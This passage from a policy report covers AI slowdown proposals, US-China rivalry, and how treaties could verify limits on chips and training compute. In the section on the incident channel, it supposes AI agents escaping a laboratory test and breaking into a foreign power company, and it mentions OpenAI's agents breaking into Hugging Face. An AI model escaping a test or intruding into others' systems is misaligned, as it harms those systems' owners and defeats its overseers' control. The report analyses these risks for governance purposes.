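Real development times could not keep halving, because experiments and new chips take time. The waits would also slow a real company less than in this example, since older models could work on the successor during them. A company might avoid the rule altogether by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable".

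Existing laws are less ambitious. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These minimum duties are the same for every such developer that sells in Europe, but the Act does not limit how fast they develop AI. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its penalties are up to $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of turnover for the same company.

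Companies can also satisfy the wording of a law without changing much. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that other companies could write risk reports that reveal little. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have consequences. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block a model would address part of this if they were willing to use that power.

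Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees another problem with giving regulators so much power. In a comment quoted by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to a court would help, though appeals could delay an urgent order.

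Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Even a partial slowdown lets companies outside it catch up. Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their old pace, while everyone else continues at that pace. The lead disappears after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then, the leaders have delayed their own progress by

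(1 − *s*) × *L*/(1 − *s*) = *L* months.

A developer can slow to half speed for twice as long as it can stop before losing its lead, but it gains no more time in total. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a slowdown that preserved the American lead could provide at most one year of the extra year or two he hopes for.

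The calculation assumes that outsiders keep their old pace, but companies that follow the leaders often learn from the leaders' methods and products, so they might slow down too. A federal law would also cover American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. For foreign competitors, Amodei relies on limiting their access to advanced chips and on agreements between governments.

Congress may be more willing to pass such a law now that Democrats have won a majority, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), but Trump could veto it. He rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set rules stricter than any federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with it.

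### Three developers and one doubtful test

Suppose developers A, B and C agree to pause if any of their models can complete at least half of all AI research tasks of a certain kind without help. They test this with a sample of 100 tasks, and B's new model completes 46.

That is below the limit, but a model that could do half of such tasks would score 46 or less about 24 per cent of the time, just because of which tasks were sampled. If B tested such a model on three fresh sets of 100 tasks, it would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one score below 50, so B should not be free to choose which result to report. A larger test would be more informative, because with 400 tasks the same model would score 46 per cent or less only 6 per cent of the time.

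If the companies have made only conditional pledges, B will probably announce that its model is below the limit and continue. A and C know only what B tells them. They promised to pause if their rivals verifiably did so, and B has not, so they continue as well.

Embedded evaluators could check whether B gave the model enough time and the right tools, and ran the test more than once. If they concluded that 46 understated the model's ability, they could publish that, subject to redactions. A and C would then have good reason to worry, but nobody would have to stop.

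A standards body could have decided what to do about doubtful scores before anyone knew whose model would get one. It might, for example, require a pause at a score of 42 instead of 50. That would catch about 96 per cent of models that can do half of all such tasks, but it would also stop about 38 per cent of models that can do only 40 per cent of them. B would have to pause under this rule unless it left the scheme.

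Under the White House Accord, B's internal team, auditor and board committee might all discuss the result. The committee could decide to stop, but the Accord does not set a score at which it must do so, and B does not have to tell A and C. If B raised the matter at one of the companies' meetings and all three agreed to delay their products, they might break competition law.

A regulator with the powers Amodei proposes could order B to stop until it had completed the larger test, and could penalise B if it refused. A and C would not have to rely on B's word, and the three companies would not need an agreement with each other. B would still have a reason to avoid testing in the first place, so the law would have to require tests on a fixed schedule, run by people B had not chosen.

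The regulator would also have to decide what A and C could do while B waited. If the larger test took three weeks and only B had to stop, B could lose its lead to a rival one week behind, even if its model turned out to be below the limit. Making all three wait would protect B's position, but A and C would lose three weeks because of B's doubtful result.

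## Rivalry and agreements between states

A national regulator could make developers A, B and C all wait for a doubtful test result, but a fourth developer in another country could continue. In debates about AI, that country is usually China. Joy thought in 2000 that the new technologies differed from the atomic bomb because no "implacable enemy" was driving anyone to build them. If the United States and China have since become such enemies over AI, his account of what drives development is out of date.

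### Enemies, rivals and customers

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and named "global dominance" in AI as the goal. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins" in November 2026, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is arms-race reasoning in the strict sense, because it justifies one side's build-up by the other's.

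Other official statements are milder. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that he sought to strangle China or change its regime, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. A working group from the American and Chinese armed forces had met in Shanghai in November to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters. The United States also licenses sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, whereas in 1944 it licensed no equipment for Germany's uranium project.

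The two countries are therefore rivals that trade with each other while preparing against each other. Their rivalry is stronger than Joy described, but they are not implacable enemies. The drivers he listed also remain. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules on AI but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection comes from the economic system and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

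### Whether both states want the same thing

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so Bessent's talk of an "SI race" is weak evidence that both governments are racing to build machines that surpass people at everything. Much of the Action Plan concerns faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and wider use of AI by government and the armed forces.

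China's published targets are also largely about use. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models a year behind the best.

These plans don't show that Chinese leaders would be content to come second. A government may emphasise adoption because it is short of advanced chips, and it could change its goal when its chips improve. Some Chinese companies already aim for more than adoption. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence.

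How much a government would lose by making an agreement depends on what it wants from AI. One that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would lose fairly little by accepting a limit on the most capable models, provided that it could keep using existing ones. A government that expects the first superintelligence to determine the balance of power would give up what it wants most by accepting the same limit.

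### Talking about a race

People who invoke a race between countries often have an interest in doing so. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI argued that America would effectively lose if Chinese developers could train on any data while copyright law restricted American ones. A looser reading of copyright would also save OpenAI money. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres, Trump defended new ones by saying, "If it's not this country, there's somebody else outside". Such arguments may be correct, but they are poor evidence of what China is doing.

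Costly actions are better evidence that the rivalry is real. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, at the expense of some of its own most valuable companies. The government would be unlikely to do this if it had invented the rivalry only to please those companies.

Public refusals can be misleading too. In September 2026, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Yet his officials had just held a first dialogue on AI risks with China, and two months later he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in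 Shenzhen that same week.

Chinese officials used gentler language. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a ministry spokesman welcomed further talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. None of these officials offered to slow down in their statements, which came within six weeks of the American developers' call for pacing.

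*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race has begun. Such talk encourages each side to see the other as a threat, which makes cooperation harder and can start a real race. It also makes careful public debate look like a delay the country must avoid. The paper suggests presenting AI as a shared opportunity instead.

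The two-company grid from the start of the report shows how words alone could have this effect. When the payoff for being fast alone is 2, each party prefers to be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 50 per cent. Suppose each government puts that chance at 60 per cent, and a year of speeches about winning lowers it to 40. Both then speed up, although the payoffs have not changed, and each takes the other's speed as proof that the speeches were right. If the payoff for being fast alone were 4, both would have been racing already, and kinder speeches would not stop them.

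Part of the rivalry would probably continue however the two states talked about it, because AI has military uses and no higher authority can punish either state for breaking a promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. China has also worked to replace American chips while its diplomats talked about cooperation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that China began some of this work in response to American restrictions, but a rivalry that started with a misunderstanding can become real before anyone tries to end it.

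The evidence is therefore stronger for a contest over chips, markets and military power than for a race between the two governments to build superintelligence. Rhetoric could do the most damage by turning that contest into such a race.

### What an agreement would have to contain

A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for an inspector to verify. A usable agreement has to specify which activity it limits, the threshold at which the limit applies, how each side can check the other's compliance, and what happens after a breach.

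In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most detailed draft agreements. The American non-profit expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

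This is far stricter than pacing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed limit. A looser treaty could set a higher limit and raise it each year as safety research advanced, but it would still need the same four parts.

The limit of 16 chips would let a person own a small unregistered group without being able to break the main limit of 10²⁴ operations quickly. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand hidden chips could reach it in 29 days.

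The response to a breach is the hardest part to write. If one side simply resumes when it catches the other cheating, the cheater keeps whatever lead it has gained. Say that a secret project runs at a fraction *h* of normal speed, the other side discovers it after *d* months and then needs *m* months to restart its own work. The cheater's lead is

*h*(*d* + *m*).

If a secret project runs at a tenth of normal speed and is discovered after a year, and other states then need three months to restart their own work, the project gains six weeks. At half speed, it gains seven and a half months. Checks therefore don't have to find every secret project quickly, as long as they keep such projects small. Scher and colleagues think a resumed race could kill everyone, so they do not rely on other states restarting. Their draft agreement lets members act to stop a dangerous project, possibly by force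 as a last resort.

The parties also have to agree on who acts first, the issue that divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan. The United States would give up more by stopping because it has more advanced chips. China would expose more of its industry to foreign inspectors if the United States could already see much of its own.

### Finding the chips

Chips are a convenient starting point for an agreement between states because few factories can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, number each one and track it to a registered data centre.

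A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Action Plan recommended exploring such location checks to keep American chips out of rival countries, but states could also use them to support a treaty.

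This method misses chips sold before the register existed and chips from factories that inspectors cannot enter. Smuggling is already a problem. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all equivalent to H100s and worked together in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but the figure shows how complete a register would have to be.

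Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a summary of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, match their records to the log, and repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the log is accurate.

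Inspectors could check how a developer uses its chips by examining a small random sample. If a developer with 100,000 registered chips secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspecting 300 would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The developer could defeat the check by altering the chips' records, so the chips would have to resist tampering by owners who can take them apart. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest adding separate monitoring devices outside the chips, so that neither country has to trust hardware made by the other. They warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology.

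### Data centres and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But the size of a forbidden data centre depends on the limit. The following estimates assume a 90-day training run and 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling. The largest example is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Electric power |
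|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit** | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| **2 × 10²⁵, about GPT-4** | 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| **5 × 10²⁶, about Grok 4** | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |

A site that draws 225 megawatts needs as much electricity as a city, while one that draws half a megawatt could be in an office building. A stricter limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but violations can be much smaller and harder to detect. Satellites and electricity meters would therefore be useful for enforcing a cap near the present frontier but nearly useless for enforcing the draft's cap.

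Electricity use is also a poor indicator of what a data centre is being used for, because one answering customers' questions can draw as much power as one training a new model. A developer could also split a training run among several small sites, although moving data between them would slow the work.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can compare its equipment with the register, read the logs and question the staff. To find an undeclared one, they need the right to visit a suspicious building at short notice. Outsiders who suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme had no such right. Even with it, a delay in admitting inspectors could matter more than it does for nuclear material, because an operator can stop a training run and erase its files in minutes, while uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards.

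Both governments would also fear espionage, because an inspector who can see enough of a model to judge how dangerous it is may be able to steal the methods used to build it. METR faces a mild version of this problem at Anthropic, even though the two organisations are not military rivals.

Insiders can reveal work that leaves no visible sign outside. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because the same police watch them all and managers choose people they trust. The Soviet programme employed far more than 200 people and continued for years before a senior scientist defected. AI may also weaken this check, because a laboratory that hands its research to AI agents needs fewer people who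 might talk.

Several imperfect checks can together catch most breaches of an agreement. If three checks each miss half of all breaches, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in eight. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that fail for different reasons. But a state that can fool one inspector may fool another in the same way, so one in eight is an optimistic estimate.

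### When less computing is enough

A limit on computing power works only if dangerous models need a lot of it, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

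At that rate, a fixed limit of *C* operations allows after *t* months what would originally have taken

*C* × 2^(*t*/8).

After two years, a developer who obeyed the limit could train a model that would have needed 8 times as much computing at the start, and after five years about 180 times as much. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, and if this rate held, a developer could have matched it with fewer than 10²⁴ operations by the time Scher and colleagues published their draft.

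The coalition could lower the limit as methods improved, but to hold capability constant for five years it would have to lower it 180-fold, from what 320 H100s can compute in 90 days to what two can. No inspector could find every pair of chips, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make training more efficient and to keep track of the researchers who could do it. The ban is close to Joy's idea of not seeking certain knowledge, and it is harder to check than anything involving hardware.

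A treaty might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain in efficiency depends on scale and is far smaller for small models. If so, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods, and the five-year figure is too pessimistic. Limits on training also don't cover later improvements, such as giving a model more computing time to work on each problem. On any of these estimates, a limit on computing gains years at most, unless the parties can also limit methods or agree on tests of what models can do.

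### Keeping ahead or threatening to attack

Some people think the United States should rely on its lead instead of a treaty. Export controls could delay Chinese developers, and American developers could use the extra time to work on safety. Amodei's plan depends partly on this.

The controls have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. Trump similarly said that if America didn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Chips that China makes itself cannot be counted at Western factories, so controls that succeed today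 may make a treaty harder to verify later.

They also make China less willing to cooperate. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that its commerce ministry complained in December that the new rules were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. It had threatened countermeasures before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing may see an American plan to slow down safely while holding China back as a plan to win. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make AI safer, and a government that says it must stay ahead may never feel able to do that.

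*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests deterrence. It argues that a state would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The state could disrupt the project with spies or cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

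Deterrence is attractive to two governments that have few inspectors and little trust between them, because it requires neither. But each side must know what the other is building, and both must agree on when a project has gone too far. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack that everyone can see, this kind threatens a strike before a danger appears, based on intelligence that may be wrong. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance that one side mistook ordinary progress for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 40 per cent. Better algorithms would also make deterrence harder by allowing projects to be small and scattered, with no obvious target to bomb.

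| | What it requires | What happens if the rival continues | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional agreement** | Checks that both sides accept | The other side resumes or acts against the project | Secret work escapes the checks |
| **Keeping a lead** | Control over chips that the rival cannot replace | The leader has only as much time as its lead allows | The rival makes or smuggles chips, or the leader never slows down |
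| **Deterrence** | Knowledge of the rival's projects and the means to damage them | Sabotage, then possibly military strikes | A mistake starts a war |

Governments can combine these strategies. The United States could offer to sell China more chips if China let inspectors monitor how it used them, and a credible threat of sabotage might make inspection seem the better option. A combination would still depend on what each side expects to gain from being first. Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed deterrence and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. A government that believed this would see little to gain from winning, and could prefer restraint if it expected its rival to hold back as well. It would have much less reason to cheat than a government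 that expected to control the result.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI under this process in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit itself had produced "no specific new AI developments".

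Bessent described the aims more fully on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

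The incident channel could be valuable even if nobody slows down. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American laboratory's test and broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked, and an early warning could prevent them from retaliating. But to give that warning, a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, perhaps before it understood what had happened. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

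Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

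This understanding specifies only one of the four parts of a usable agreement, the activity it covers. It does not define a major action or how much a human must do, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could count as involved. It has no announced checks and no response to a breach. It also would not slow the development of AI, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". A government might accept such a rule because it gives up little by doing so, as may have happened with the ban on biological weapons.

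UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that the two sides had confirmed a follow-up meeting for 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as upcoming on 24 November, and proposed that it next address what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place on that date or produced anything. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
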